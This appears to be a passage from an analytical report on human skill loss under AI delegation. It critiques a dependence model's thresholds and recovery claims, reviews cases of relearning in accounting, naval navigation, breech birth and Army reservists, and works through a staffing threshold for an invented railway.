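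The equations have two stable states. In one, people keep their full capability and delegate nothing, and this state is stable as long as K is below 1. In the other, people delegate everything and have no capability left, and this state is always stable. A society's starting point determines which state it ends up in.

Park and colleagues then simulated 100 workers over 200 time steps, with 50 runs at each level of AI capability. The workers began with a capability of about 0.8 and delegated about a tenth of their tasks. In some runs, the researchers represented generational change by replacing 2% of the workers at each step with newcomers who had only the average capability of the current group.

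| AI capability (K) | Average human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The model's threshold is about 0.85, where the curve is steepest. Changing the settings moved it between roughly 0.82 and 0.92. The collapse is steep because a better AI leads people to delegate more, which erodes their skill, and the wider gap between their skill and the AI's gives them more reason to delegate.

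To compare K with real systems, Park and colleagues divided AI scores by expert scores on four tests of general knowledge, coding, medicine and law. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.57, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. They capped each ratio at 1, and AI has since improved enough that current models would be at or very near the cap. At K = 1 the independent state is no longer stable, so complete dependence is the only outcome the equations allow unless something limits delegation.

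Mandatory practice is one such limit. With K at 0.9, the simulations gave these results:

| Share of tasks that people must do without AI | Average human capability at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues correctly say that the 20% rule preserved 92% more capability (0.305 compared with 0.159). But 0.305 is less than a third of full capability, and the workers started at about 0.8. Only the 40% rule kept more than half in these simulations, although the paper's introduction says the 20% rule preserves most human capability.

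AI failures had a similar effect, because they forced people to practise. At the same K, capability ended at 0.127 if the AI never failed and at 0.346 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time. Park and colleagues also tested what would happen if people put the time they saved into another skill. Total capability rose slightly, but only until the AI became good at the second skill too.

### Recovery with the AI switched off

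Park and colleagues write that even removing the AI completely cannot restore a capability that has fallen close to zero. Their capability equation gives a different answer. With delegation at zero, the forgetting term disappears and the time to climb from nothing to a capability H is:

t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / (α(1 + ε))

With ε at 0.01, people reach half of full capability after about 4.6/α and nine tenths after about 6.7/α. Park and colleagues give the timescale as 1/(αε), or 100/α. That figure would hold if people kept learning at their very slow initial rate, but in the equation learning speeds up as skill returns, so the hundredfold delay does not follow from their model.

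The paper also gives inconsistent times for recovery to half capability. With α at 0.05, the figure is about 2,000 time units in the supplement but 77.8 in the main text. The equation gives 92 units when capability starts at zero and 78 when it starts at 0.01, so the main text appears to be right for a start just above zero. Full delegation reduces capability from 1 to one half in 23 units. Recovery therefore takes about four times as long as loss, not "orders of magnitude" longer as the paper states.

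Continued delegation is a much stronger barrier to recovery. With the simulation's learning and forgetting rates, capability can grow from near zero only if people do more than about 37.5% of the tasks themselves. A temporary shutdown is not enough. If a capable AI returns when people are halfway to recovery, it is still better than they are, so they start delegating again and lose what they regained. In this model, recovery requires a lasting limit on delegation, which an employer or a government could impose but may be unwilling to.

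The model also leaves out the shortage of teachers. Its ε represents the education and training that help people start again, and it stays at 0.01 however long the function has been delegated. If the last instructors retired and the manuals disappeared, ε would fall. If it reached exactly zero, people with no skill could never relearn the function. A real trap could therefore come from the loss of teachers and records, which the equations treat as constant.

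Park and colleagues also claim that a society that delegates for a decade would need "centuries of sustained AI-free practice" to recover. The simulation's time unit has no fixed length, so a decade could be 10 steps or 520. The table starts with a capability of 0.8, applies ten years of complete delegation and then switches the AI off:

| Length of one time unit | Capability after ten years | Time to return to 0.8 |
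|---|---|---|
| A week | Almost 0 | 2.3 years |
| A month | 0.02 | 8 years |
| A year | 0.59 | 20 years |

These are all far shorter than centuries. The paper's slowest learning rate, 0.013, comes from its analysis of school test scores. If that is a rate per year, capability would take about 350 years to rise from zero to one half. But the forgetting rate from the same analysis is only 0.004, so a decade of complete delegation would reduce capability by 4%, and people would regain that 4% in about eight years.

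### The evidence behind the threshold

The figure of 0.85 depends partly on how the simulation begins. Workers who start at 0.8 are already worse than an AI at 0.85, so they have a reason to delegate from the first step. In other runs, described in the paper's supplement, people start with a capability of 0.95 and delegate hardly anything at first, and they keep nearly full capability for every K below 1. Because the threshold changes with people's initial skill, it cannot serve as a fixed limit on how capable AI may become.

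Another important setting is scope, the share of tasks that the AI can do at all, which Park and colleagues set at 0.7. They use it to explain why pocket calculators, which are excellent at a very narrow task, have not made people helpless. But scope appears in neither published equation, so readers cannot derive the 0.85 threshold from the equations alone.

The forgetting rates come from four data sets, each with one measured decline. Some rate will always reproduce a single decline exactly, so the good fit does not test the model, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. They also report that the rates differ by a factor of about 25, from 0.002 to 0.047, but this ratio is meaningless because the first rate is per month and the second is per practice session.

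Some of the declines are doubtful in themselves:

- For pilots, Park and colleagues take the 38% who failed a test as a 38% loss of capability. If 98% would once have passed and skill follows a bell curve, the average fell by 1.75 standard deviations. If only 75% would have passed, it fell by 0.37. They assume that nearly all the pilots had once mastered the tasks and spread the loss over 20 years.
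- For navigation, they turn a correlation of −0.68 between the use of satellite navigation and spatial memory into a decline of about 30%. A correlation shows how closely two things vary together, not how much either of them fell.
- For mathematics, they treat the lower exam scores of students who had practised with GPT-4 as forgetting. Those students were learning the material, so the result is closer to never-skilling.
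- For colonoscopy, they attribute the whole drop in the Polish doctors' detection rate to lost skill, although the mix of patients changed at the same time.

The largest dataset consists of mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues used 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and treated each country's rate of internet use as its rate of delegation. Using the internet does not necessarily mean delegating mathematics, and scores can fall for many other reasons. The average across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 500 to 489 by 2018 and then to 472 in 2022, so about 60% of the decline came in the period that included the pandemic school closures. Park and colleagues accept that these data cannot establish a cause.

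Park and colleagues prefer their model to a simple exponential decline because it needs only three parameters instead of 16. The exponential model fits the scores slightly better, explaining 96.1% of the variation compared with 94.6%. It does worse only on BIC, a measure that penalises extra parameters, scoring 547 against 521 for Park and colleagues' model (lower is better). But 15 of the exponential model's 16 parameters are the countries' starting levels. Park and colleagues' model also needs a starting level for each country, presumably its first observed score, and their count of three leaves these out. Including them would add about 69 points to their model's BIC and reverse the ranking.

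Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a "model-derived hypothesis". They consider their decay rates better supported than the two stable states or the sudden collapse, and they call for long-term studies of whether skill drops abruptly as AI improves and whether it fails to return after the AI is gone. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial comes closest to testing whether skill returns. It found no significant lasting change, but its doctors had never come near zero skill, where the model places the trap.

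## Taking a function back: what recovery required

Models of irreversible loss must assume how fast people relearn. Real recoveries show what that rate depends on, but good accounts are scarce because few organisations study themselves after withdrawing a system. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) gives the example of Amazon, which abandoned an experimental tool for rating job applicants because it marked down women. Journalists reported the bias, but no independent account shows whether the tool had changed how Amazon's recruiters judged applicants. Frimpong argues that expertise does not return by itself when an AI system is withdrawn, and cites a study of a Finnish accounting firm that had to rebuild a skill after dropping its software.

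### An accounting firm without its software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described the firm in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018) and returned to it in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The firm has nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units keeps the accounts of other companies. Part of that work is fixed-asset accounting, calculating how much value a client's buildings, machines and vehicles lose each year. In Finland a company may record one amount for this loss in its accounts and another in its tax return, and the accountant has to keep track of the difference. If nobody adjusts for the difference, it builds up over the years until its source is hard to trace. The law offers little practical guidance, so accountants learn mostly by doing the work.

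In 2008 the firm bought software that calculated both amounts and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 its managers wanted simpler IT systems, so they replaced the software with a general accounting system that could do neither. According to the 2018 paper, the firm had used the software for over a decade, but the later and fuller account gives seven years.

The researchers came to the firm in November 2016 to ask about automation in general. After three experienced accountants told them they were struggling to do fixed-asset work without the software, they changed the study's focus. The study eventually included 25 interviews with 16 people, with the last interview in 2020. Thirteen worked at the firm, two at the software's maker and one at the national association of accounting firms.

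Nobody had noticed the loss while the software ran, because it hardly ever made a mistake. Its maker updated it whenever tax law changed, and it included answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, which one accountant copied and pasted. Explanations of its calculations were also available, but the accountants rarely looked at them. "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself," said one accountant, whom the researchers call Amy. The firm had made one employee responsible for attending outside courses and passing on the material. The firm only encouraged the others to attend and never tested them.

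Amy had started fixed-asset work at about the time the software arrived, so she had never learned to do it by hand. Her colleague Sue had done it by hand for years but had forgotten how. The team therefore had both never-skilling and deskilling, which a list of job titles would not have shown.

The accountants could not say what the new system needed to do, because they did not know everything the old one had done. Managers left out, as a "luxury feature", the function that allocated the differences between the two sets of figures. The employee who had attended the courses disliked the change and soon left. Months later, clients and the tax office began to ask why the balance sheets did not match. The researchers describe only the unit's head, who also had to run the department, as still highly proficient.

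Consultants from the software's maker first traced the missing amounts with a spreadsheet and produced correct tax reports, which saved the firm from penalties. The accountants then taught themselves what they could from the tax rules, the old software's manual, and past clients' files, which they opened in a copy of the program that still worked offline. They also copied the program's tax form into a spreadsheet to work out how it had calculated its figures. They solved difficult cases together and wrote their own manuals. The firm ran workshops and sent staff to courses at the chamber of commerce, this time making attendance compulsory.

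By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. Another accountant, Mary, said she no longer had to keep checking the instructions. But this evidence comes from interviews, and nobody tested the accountants before or after. The firm was still buying outside help for its hardest cases when the researchers first reported on it. Sue's old job did not return either, since fixed assets, once a sideline for her, now took up most of her time. The firm later tried to automate the repetitive parts again, while expecting its staff to understand the rest.

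This recovery took place in one firm, while others in the profession had kept the skill. Some Finnish companies still did fixed-asset accounting by hand, the chamber of commerce offered courses, and the software's maker employed people who understood the calculations. If every firm had depended on the software and its maker had gone bankrupt, the accountants would have had the manual, the law and the old files, but fewer people to ask.

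### Celestial navigation in the US Navy

Celestial navigation is finding a ship's position by measuring the height of the sun or stars above the horizon with a sextant. The US Naval Academy at Annapolis taught it for more than a century. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015), the Academy cut the required course in 1998, three years after the satellite navigation system GPS became able to locate a receiver to within feet. The Navy's own announcement, *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), dates the removal to 2006. The full course probably ended in 1998 and any remaining lessons in 2006, when the Navy also stopped all celestial training in the fleet.

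The Navy resumed training in celestial navigation because ships had no backup if a cyberattack or a fault disabled GPS. It restarted the training for ships' navigators in 2011 and at the Naval Academy in the summer of 2015, and planned to restart it for enlisted sailors in 2016. These gaps reflect how long the Navy took to decide, so they don't measure how long it takes to relearn the skill.

Teachers were not hard to find. The US Merchant Marine Academy, which trains officers for commercial ships, had never stopped teaching celestial navigation, and one of its instructors shared his materials with the Naval Academy. The Naval Academy had also kept its sextants, although museums and yacht owners had asked for them when the course closed. A society of navigators that could have helped had disbanded in 2002. Terry Carraway, a retired captain, had founded it in the early 1980s to keep the skill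 alive, and at its peak it had more than 500 navigators. He said it disbanded because "the old celestial navigators all passed away".

The Academy restored only a little instruction in celestial navigation. The sailing magazine Ocean Navigator reported that students received three hours of theory within a broader course and did not learn to use a sextant. Officers at the Navy's school in Newport, Rhode Island, had 26 hours of classes that included sextant practice. Some Academy students also saw celestial navigation at sea, on summer cruises or in the offshore sailing team. Counting all the Academy's graduates from 2017 onwards as practitioners would greatly overstate how many could find their position without GPS.

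### Vaginal breech birth

In about 4% of pregnancies, the baby is still in the breech position at term, with its bottom or feet down instead of its head. Delivering a breech baby vaginally takes particular skill. In 2000 the Term Breech Trial reported that planned caesareans were safer for the baby, and many countries began to recommend against vaginal birth for breech babies. The skill was replaced by surgery rather than a machine, but the effect on practice was the same. *Women's experiences of planning a vaginal breech birth in Australia* describes a shrinking pool of experts and many clinicians who finish their training having attended few or no breech births.

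Medical opinion has since shifted. Critics argued that some of the trial's centres lacked expertise in breech delivery, and later results showed no clear difference between the two groups of children at age two. *Impact of implementation of a breech clinic in a tertiary hospital* lists the professional bodies that now support vaginal birth as an option, including those of Britain, France and Canada. It also reports a 2015 review in which planned caesareans cut the odds of death or serious harm to newborns by about 70%, though most of its cases came from the disputed trial.

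The change in advice did not bring the skill back. According to *Women's experiences of breech birth decision making*, many clinicians who would like to offer vaginal breech birth cannot do it safely, and they learn about it mainly on study days devoted to emergencies. This is a clear case of hysteresis. Because the safety of the birth depends on the attendant's skill, a hospital whose staff are out of practice has good reason to recommend a caesarean, and each caesarean leaves the staff with less practice.

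Even where hospitals offer vaginal breech birth, staff have few births to learn from. In Britain and the United States, less than 5% of babies in the breech position at term are born vaginally. A hospital with 4,000 births at term each year would have about 160 breech babies and, at that rate, no more than eight vaginal breech births. If 20 doctors shared those eight equally, each would attend one every two and a half years. If two specialists shared them, each would attend four a year, which is still not many but would give them some experience to draw on when teaching.

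*The OptiBreech Trial Feasibility Study* (2025) examines this approach at 13 British sites, where specialist midwives plan the care, attend the births and train their colleagues. Twenty-five years after the original trial, researchers are still defining the specialist's role so that they can test whether it works. The arrangement also makes a hospital depend on one or two people, who may leave.

Concentrating the skill cannot cover every case. *Learning Breech Birth in an Upright Position Is Influenced by Preexisting Experience* (2021), a study from Frankfurt, accepts that most hospitals need not offer planned breech births. But it argues that every obstetrician must be able to manage a breech birth, because a fast labour sometimes reveals an undetected breech baby. It also found that clinicians' earlier experience affected how they learned to deliver breech babies with the mother upright.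 A course that works for doctors who trained before 2000 may therefore not suit those who have never attended a breech birth.

### Why relearning is usually faster

Sue, the accountant who had once done the work by hand, had an advantage over Amy, who had not. People usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, as the typists in the early experiments did, because some of it remains even when they can no longer perform it. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who began the scientific study of forgetting in 1885, measured memory by how much time he saved when relearning a list.

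Armies rely on the same saving when they recall reservists. In 1993 the US Army brought back volunteers who had trained as combat engineers, the soldiers who lay mines, set explosives and build bridges. *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve* (Wisher, Kern and colleagues, 1994) followed 76 of them through a five-day refresher course. They had been away from active duty for seven months to more than ten years. The first two days covered fitness tests, shooting and general soldiering, and the other three covered 18 engineering tasks.

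Before each task, instructors invited anyone who thought they could still do it to take the test immediately. Very few volunteered, and most of those failed. After the training, soldiers completed more than 80% of their task tests without an error or a hint. Their average score on a written test of the same subjects rose from 62% to 74%. On subjects the course had left out, the average stayed at 48%, so the improvement did not come merely from retaking the test.

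Results differed widely between groups of soldiers, which the averages don't show. The table gives the share of soldiers who scored at least 70% on the written test. It separates those who had served a full tour from those who had been on active duty only for their initial training, and those above the median on the Army's aptitude test from those below it. Each group had 12 to 22 soldiers.

| Soldiers | Before the course | After the course |
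|---|---|---|
| Full tour, higher aptitude | 78% | 100% |
| Full tour, lower aptitude | 44% | 50% |
| Initial training only, higher aptitude | 25% | 83% |
| Initial training only, lower aptitude | 9% | 36% |

After the five-day refresher, the soldiers with higher aptitude scores knew at least as much about these tasks as comparable active-duty engineers at the end of their first tour. Training someone in a new specialty could take the Army several months, but comparing that with five days overstates the time saved, because the refresher covered only a selection of tasks and the soldiers were compared with the engineers only on questions about those. A fairer test would have put complete beginners through the same five days, but the exercise didn't include any.

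The Army first called up the soldiers who had left most recently, assuming they would need the least retraining. Wisher and colleagues advised it to look first at whether soldiers had served a full tour, then at aptitude, and only then at time away, which they found had no systematic effect. That finding is somewhat uncertain, because a regression in the report's appendix linked time away to the written score after training, and some of the groups they compared were too small to detect anything but a large effect.

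Time away could still matter less than planners expect if forgetting slows over the years, as it does under a power law. The same team had studied reservists recalled for the 1991 Gulf War and found that their skills faded fastest soon after they left. Evans (1992) observed 241 infantrymen from the same call-up in refresher training. Most did well, and their basic skills showed little sign of decay.

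Wisher and colleagues stress that these results apply to step-by-step tasks and not necessarily to work that depends on judgement. The tests also came straight after the lessons, and nobody tested the soldiers again a few weeks later. A soldier who has just watched an instructor may copy the steps correctly and soon forget them. The soldiers who had needed the most hints did worst on the final written test, which suggests that some had passed without really relearning the task.

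The speed also depended on a teaching organisation ready to start. The engineers had about one instructor for every six soldiers, a written programme and dummy mines to practise on. A retired workforce of the same size with no instructors, equipment or syllabus would probably need much longer, even if its members remembered just as much.

### Could people forget how to build nuclear weapons?

Losing tacit knowledge is usually a danger, but many people would welcome its loss in nuclear weapons design. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb. They argued that textbook physics will survive, but that designing a weapon also takes practical judgement that designers learn from one another. If design work stopped and no new generation learned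 that judgement, it would be lost when the last designers died. Anyone who wanted the weapon again would have to go through something like the original invention.

MacKenzie and Spinardi based their argument partly on history. They recount in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that physicists at first expected design to be the easy part of building the bomb. One future Nobel laureate advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos, but it ended up with several thousand staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American designers in the 1990s. By then computer programs of up to a million lines simulated the explosions, but the designers insisted that using them still required human judgement. At most a few dozen fully experienced designers remained in the United States, and their number was falling quickly.

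Even if people lost the skill to build an atomic bomb, they would still know that it works. A later team could therefore start with a confidence the original team lacked, and could avoid methods that had failed. Likewise, people who want to take back any delegated function know that humans once managed it.

A detailed description of the American atomic bomb did not let the Soviet Union build one faster than the Americans had. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents the description and a sketch with measurements. Stalin made the project a top priority and the country had excellent physicists, but copying the bomb still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

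These cases are good evidence that knowing a thing can be built, even with a drawing in hand, does not make building it quick. They are weaker evidence of how much of the delay came from missing tacit knowledge, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by the war, and instructions could not have removed that work.

MacKenzie and Spinardi do not claim the loss would be permanent. They accept that someone willing to take shortcuts could build a crude device fairly quickly, as South Africa did to some extent. Their argument therefore describes a slow recovery, unless the deadline is short or the weapon has to meet modern standards.

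Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that disarmament would become harder to reverse if states also dismantled the materials, institutions and shared beliefs that support the weapons, instead of relying only on people forgetting how to build them. By the same reasoning, an operator who wants to be able to resume an automated function cannot rely on keeping a few experts on the payroll if their workplace, equipment and legal authority to do the job have gone.

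### Learning when no expert is left

Documents can preserve explicit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of this as knowledge that people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy. The old client files helped the Finnish accountants more than a book of rules alone would have, because the files held real cases with the correct answers. The accountants could attempt a calculation, compare the result and look for their mistake. An organisation that wants to preserve a function should therefore archive worked cases, including difficult ones, as well as procedures.

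Learning without a teacher is most practical where mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. A student of celestial navigation can take a sight with a sextant, work out the ship's position and check it against GPS within minutes. A skilled navigator gets within about a mile and a half of the true position, which gives the student a target. A midwife cannot learn breech delivery by trial and error on real births. She can practise on a model, but somebody has to know whether the model behaves like a real birth.

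Film shows the timing and movement that written instructions leave out, but it gives a learner no feedback on his mistakes. Even the man who revived riddle making needed the last riddle maker to explain some details.

An AI tutor could provide some of this missing correction. It can explain an old manual, invent practice cases, mark the answers and, increasingly, comment on a video of someone at work. Its knowledge of a lost skill would come from what people recorded and from any experience it had gained by doing the work. If the last practitioners never recorded how a good joint feels, the tutor could only guess, and a learner with no expert to ask might not notice that it was guessing. The evidence on AI tutors also comes mainly from subjects that still have human teachers, such as the school mathematics in the Turkish experiment.

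The closest precedent is again the accounting firm, whose staff learned from the software they had lost. People could learn the same way from an AI system that has taken over a function, and could also ask it questions. But the accounting software had provided explanations for the seven years it was running, and hardly anyone had read them. Staff studied its methods only once they had to do the work themselves.

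A tutor must also be available and trusted when people need it. If a supplier's bankruptcy or a cyberattack shuts down the automated system, a tutor that runs on the same supplier's servers will stop working too. If people have withdrawn the system because they no longer trust it, they have little reason to trust its lessons. An operator could reduce both risks by storing a separate copy of the tutor on its own machines and checking the lessons against archived cases while some experts are still alive.

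Practitioners who trained with an AI tutor have recovered a skill if they can perform it with the tutor off. Learning from a machine counts as much as learning from a master or a book. But a controller who needs the AI to suggest each step in balancing the grid has not recovered the skill, even if everyone calls the AI a tutor.

A country can take a function back and still depend on an AI to teach it. Suppose an AI trains 50 people who all pass an unaided test, but none of them could train anyone else. The country has the function back for now, but if the AI fails ten years later, nobody will be able to train their replacements. An operator could check for this in advance by asking some of the AI's graduates to train the next class without it, and then testing that class on cases from the archive.

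## Combining the measures into a threshold

An operator that can test its staff and knows how fast they relearn can compare how many people could do the work by a given date with how many the work requires. The arithmetic is easy, but several inputs are hard to obtain.

### Output, deadline and duration

The operator first decides what people must deliver without the machine, which may be much less than normal service. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises infrastructure operators to set a "service delivery target" based on what their most critical customers need, such as a certain number of megawatts or gallons a day. This advice is part of its guidance on cutting vital equipment off from other networks during a cyberattack.

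Operators also have to decide how soon people must deliver this output, and for how long. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wants operators to be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months". A team large enough to cover one night may be too small for three months, because people need days off.

Some laws set both an output and a deadline. From January 2027, companies must connect Californians who ask for a human customer service agent to one within 15 minutes, or schedule the conversation within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). A company can work out from its call volume how many agents it needs to meet the deadline, but a fast answer does not show that the agent can solve the problem without AI.

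The rest of the calculation uses the example of an invented railway where software sets the signals and routes. If the software fails, the goal is for people to run half the timetable within four weeks and to keep it going for a month. This takes 700 signallers, allowing for shifts and days off.

### A shortage that refresher courses can fix

The railway has 1,000 licensed signallers and groups them by recency. Of these, 400 still set routes by hand every week, and 90% of them would pass an unaided test. The other 600 last did so about 16 weeks ago, and 36% of them would pass. Multiplying each group by its pass rate gives the number of practitioners:

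(400 × 0.90) + (600 × 0.36) = 360 + 216 = 576

The railway is 124 signallers short, although it has 300 more licence holders than it needs. But 384 of the idle signallers would fail the test today, and many of them could relearn the work quickly. Suppose one instructor can take six of them through a one-week refresher course and 80% pass at the end. Each instructor then adds 4.8 signallers a week. The table shows how many signallers the railway would have by the deadline:

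| Instructors | After 1 week | After 2 weeks | After 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 586 | 595 | 614 |
| 6 | 605 | 634 | 691 |
| 7 | 610 | 643 | 710 |
| 10 | 624 | 672 | 768 |

With seven instructors, the railway reaches 700 within the four-week deadline. With six, it would reach 700 a few days late, so the loss is irreversible only for that deadline. If the railway had one week, it would need 26 instructors. With no instructors, it would stay at 576 indefinitely unless people could relearn from manuals and practice.

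The table assumes that the software is off, so everyone who can do the work is doing it and keeping in practice. If the railway runs the courses while the software is still on, the idle signallers keep losing skill. At the rate behind the 36% figure, about 13 of the 216 who can still pass would drop below the standard in the first week, while two instructors would add only about ten. The number able to pass would fall for more than a month before rising, and would reach 700 after about 33 weeks instead of 13.

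### When refresher courses are not enough

Refresher courses can help only people who once had the skill. If all 384 idle signallers who now fail took a course and 80% passed, the railway would have 883 competent signallers. If it needed more, it would have to train new ones, which takes far longer.

Suppose the railway wants to be able to run nearly its whole timetable by hand, which takes 950 signallers, and has five years to prepare. If 10% of its signallers leave each year, its current 883 will shrink to about 521 by the deadline, even if they all keep practising. The railway therefore needs 429 new signallers, rather than the 67 it is short of today. If an instructor can bring two people to full competence in five years, that takes 215 instructors. A railway that can spare only 100 will end up with about 721 signallers. The loss is then irreversible for this output and deadline, although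 the same railway could run half its timetable by hand after a few weeks of courses.

The general rule uses four numbers. N is the number of people required, and A is the number who can do the work now. R is the number that refresher courses could add by the deadline, and T is the number that new training could add by then. If the deadline is distant, the operator must first subtract from A the people who will have left by then.

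| Comparison | State of the function |
|---|---|
| A is at least N | People could take it back now |
| A is below N, but A + R is enough | Refresher courses can restore it in time |
| A + R is below N, but A + R + T is enough | New training can restore it in time |
| A + R + T is below N | The loss is irreversible for this output and deadline |

Forecasts of irreversible loss often leave out these numbers. Gartner, a research and consulting firm, predicts in *AI's Double-Edged Sword* that by 2030 half of enterprises will face "irreversible skill shortages" in at least two critical roles. Its evidence includes the 12 to 18 months that it often takes to fill senior posts in software, recruiting and law. An employer who fills a post after 18 months has still recovered, though slowly, so the figure does not support "irreversible".

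### Measured and assumed inputs

A real railway could measure most of the inputs, but the ones in this example are assumptions:

| Input | Value in the example | Where a real value would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Licence holders | 1,000 | The licence register |
| Recency | 400 in practice, 600 idle | Logs of routes set by hand |
| Pass rates | 90% and 36% | Unaided tests of a random sample of each group |
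| People required | 700 | A staffing plan, checked in a drill |
| Refresher course | Six people per instructor, 80% pass | A trial course |

The 36% comes from the US Army's prediction method for a task with a score of 140 after 16 weeks. The class size and the 80% loosely follow the Army's refresher course for combat engineers. The Army's pass rate counted tests of single tasks, and fewer soldiers may have passed every test. If only half of the signallers passed the refresher course, the railway would need 11 instructors instead of seven to meet the four-week deadline.

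The result depends most on how long the idle signallers have been out of practice and on the shape of the forgetting curve:

| Idle signallers last practised | Pass rate | Total able to work |
|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks ago | 60% | 720 |
| 16 weeks ago | 36% | 576 |
| 26 weeks ago | 19% | 474 |
| 1 year ago, exponential decay | 4% | 382 |
| 1 year ago, power law | 24% | 503 |

The training simulation by Stothard and Nicholson was similarly sensitive to the curve. An operator can avoid much of the problem by testing people instead of forecasting their scores. If the railway tested 50 randomly chosen idle signallers and 18 passed, the true pass rate would probably lie between 24% and 50%. If the other group's 90% is correct, the total would then be between 505 and 659, which is below 700, so one round of tests would be enough to establish the shortage.

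The sum also leaves out how well signallers work together. Stothard and Nicholson point out that shooting well is not enough to make a good infantryman, and list the step from individual to team skills as a gap in the research. A railway with 700 competent signallers may still struggle if they have never handed trains over to each other without the software.

### False alarms

The register omits people who have left. Suppose the railway has 300 former signallers, half of them would return, and half of those would pass after a refresher course. This latent reserve of 75 would reduce the shortage from 124 to 49. But the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that in a crisis, operators will compete for the same suppliers and specialists. If four railways each count on the same 75 people, they will get about 19 each.

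Foreign signallers could also fill the gap if they know the equipment and have permission to work. But if the same software runs railways across Europe and fails everywhere at once, they will be needed at home. The railway should therefore count them only for failures confined to its own country, and only if it has an agreement with their employers.

Sometimes fewer people need the skill, or none do. If new signals were so simple that 500 people could run half the timetable, 576 would be enough. Very few people today could connect telephone calls on a manual switchboard, but that is harmless because nobody plans to run a telephone network that way. The operator should recalculate how many practitioners it needs as often as it counts the ones it has.

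Forecasts can also be too pessimistic, as the Army's was for the artillery soldiers' third retest. If the idle signallers passed at the same 79% rate as those soldiers, the railway would have 834 people and no shortage. A forecast of poor results is a good reason to test people, but an operator should have the test results before it pays for a large training programme.

### Missed losses

Practice logs can hide a loss of skill if they record hours at the desk instead of routes set by hand. If half of the 400 signallers counted as in practice had only watched the software and were as rusty as the idle ones, the total would fall from 576 to 468.

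Trainees who learned with AI are harder to spot because they have new certificates and recent practice. If 100 of the 400 were such trainees and only 30% of them could work unaided, the total would be 516. Refresher courses would also help them less, since they never had the skill. The railway should record them as a separate group and plan to train them from the beginning.

The total number of competent staff does not reveal whether essential knowledge belongs to only one person. Suppose a railway has 900 competent signallers, but only one knows how to restart a major junction after a complete shutdown. Without that person, the railway could not run trains through the junction. If that person has a 90% chance of passing the test and an 80% chance of being available, the railway has a 72% chance of restarting the junction. A second person with the same chances would raise it to 92%, if the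 two do not tend to be away together. The operator should therefore make the comparison for every essential role as well as for the whole workforce.

A missed loss can do more harm than a false alarm, because the last instructors may have retired before anyone tries to hire successors, while a false alarm only leads the railway to pay for some unnecessary courses. This favours acting when the lower end of the estimate falls below the need, even if the middle is still above it.

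### When the count becomes a target

If a regulator fined the railway for having fewer than 700 able signallers, the cheapest response might be to change the test. Lowering the pass mark by 4.5 points on a test with a standard deviation of ten points would raise the total from 576 to about 705 without improving anyone's skills. The railway could also choose its best people for the sample, rehearse the expected questions or claim that 550 people could run half the timetable.

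The number of people who pass the test is a better target than the number of licences or the pass rate, provided that someone outside the company sets the pass mark and chooses the sample. A minimum number of licences rewards employers for keeping people on the register who can no longer do the work. Employers can raise the pass rate by removing those people, but this adds no signallers and loses some who could have returned after a week's course.

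Some organisations would gain from making the shortage look worse: a training company could sell more courses, and a union could argue for more jobs. An outside examiner protects against both overstating and understating the shortage. CISA's *Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs)* similarly call for outside experts to test computer defences regularly, sometimes without warning. An examiner whom the operator pays and can replace may still be lenient, so a regulator should appoint the examiner.

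### Unannounced manual drills

An unannounced drill, in which the operator switches off the automation, checks several parts of the estimate at once. It shows whether people turn up, whether the equipment still works by hand and whether the team can cooperate. If all 576 signallers could do the work but only 80% answered the call, the railway would have 461. A scheduled test would not reveal this problem because everyone would have arranged to be there.

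Surprise drills also prevent last-minute practice. If people know the date and the fault in advance, a drill mainly measures how well they prepared for it.

The main objection is that drills on live systems can hurt people. A signalling mistake could cause a collision, and an airline could not give its pilots false airspeed readings with passengers on board. Partial drills are safer but less informative. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends that operators periodically test the isolation of all their vital systems, because testing only some of them may not reveal every dependency.

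A surprise drill can also test the wrong people, because it involves whoever is on duty, and they are mostly signallers who are already in practice. To check the other 600, the railway has to call up some of them at random. If the estimate is right, about 58 of every 100 people called from the whole register would turn up and pass. With 100 people called, the number would rarely fall below 48 by chance, so a result of 40 would show that the estimate was too high.

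Operators can get most of the benefit without the danger by holding surprise drills in a simulator. On the live system, the railway could tell staff the month of a drill but not the day, and hold it on a quiet night with a speed limit and the software ready to take over. The speed limit matters because tired or startled people make mistakes, and if a drill injured someone, the railway would probably not be allowed to hold another. The signallers would know that the software could take over, so a good result would slightly overstate their ability to work without it.

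### Rules and guidance on fallback skill

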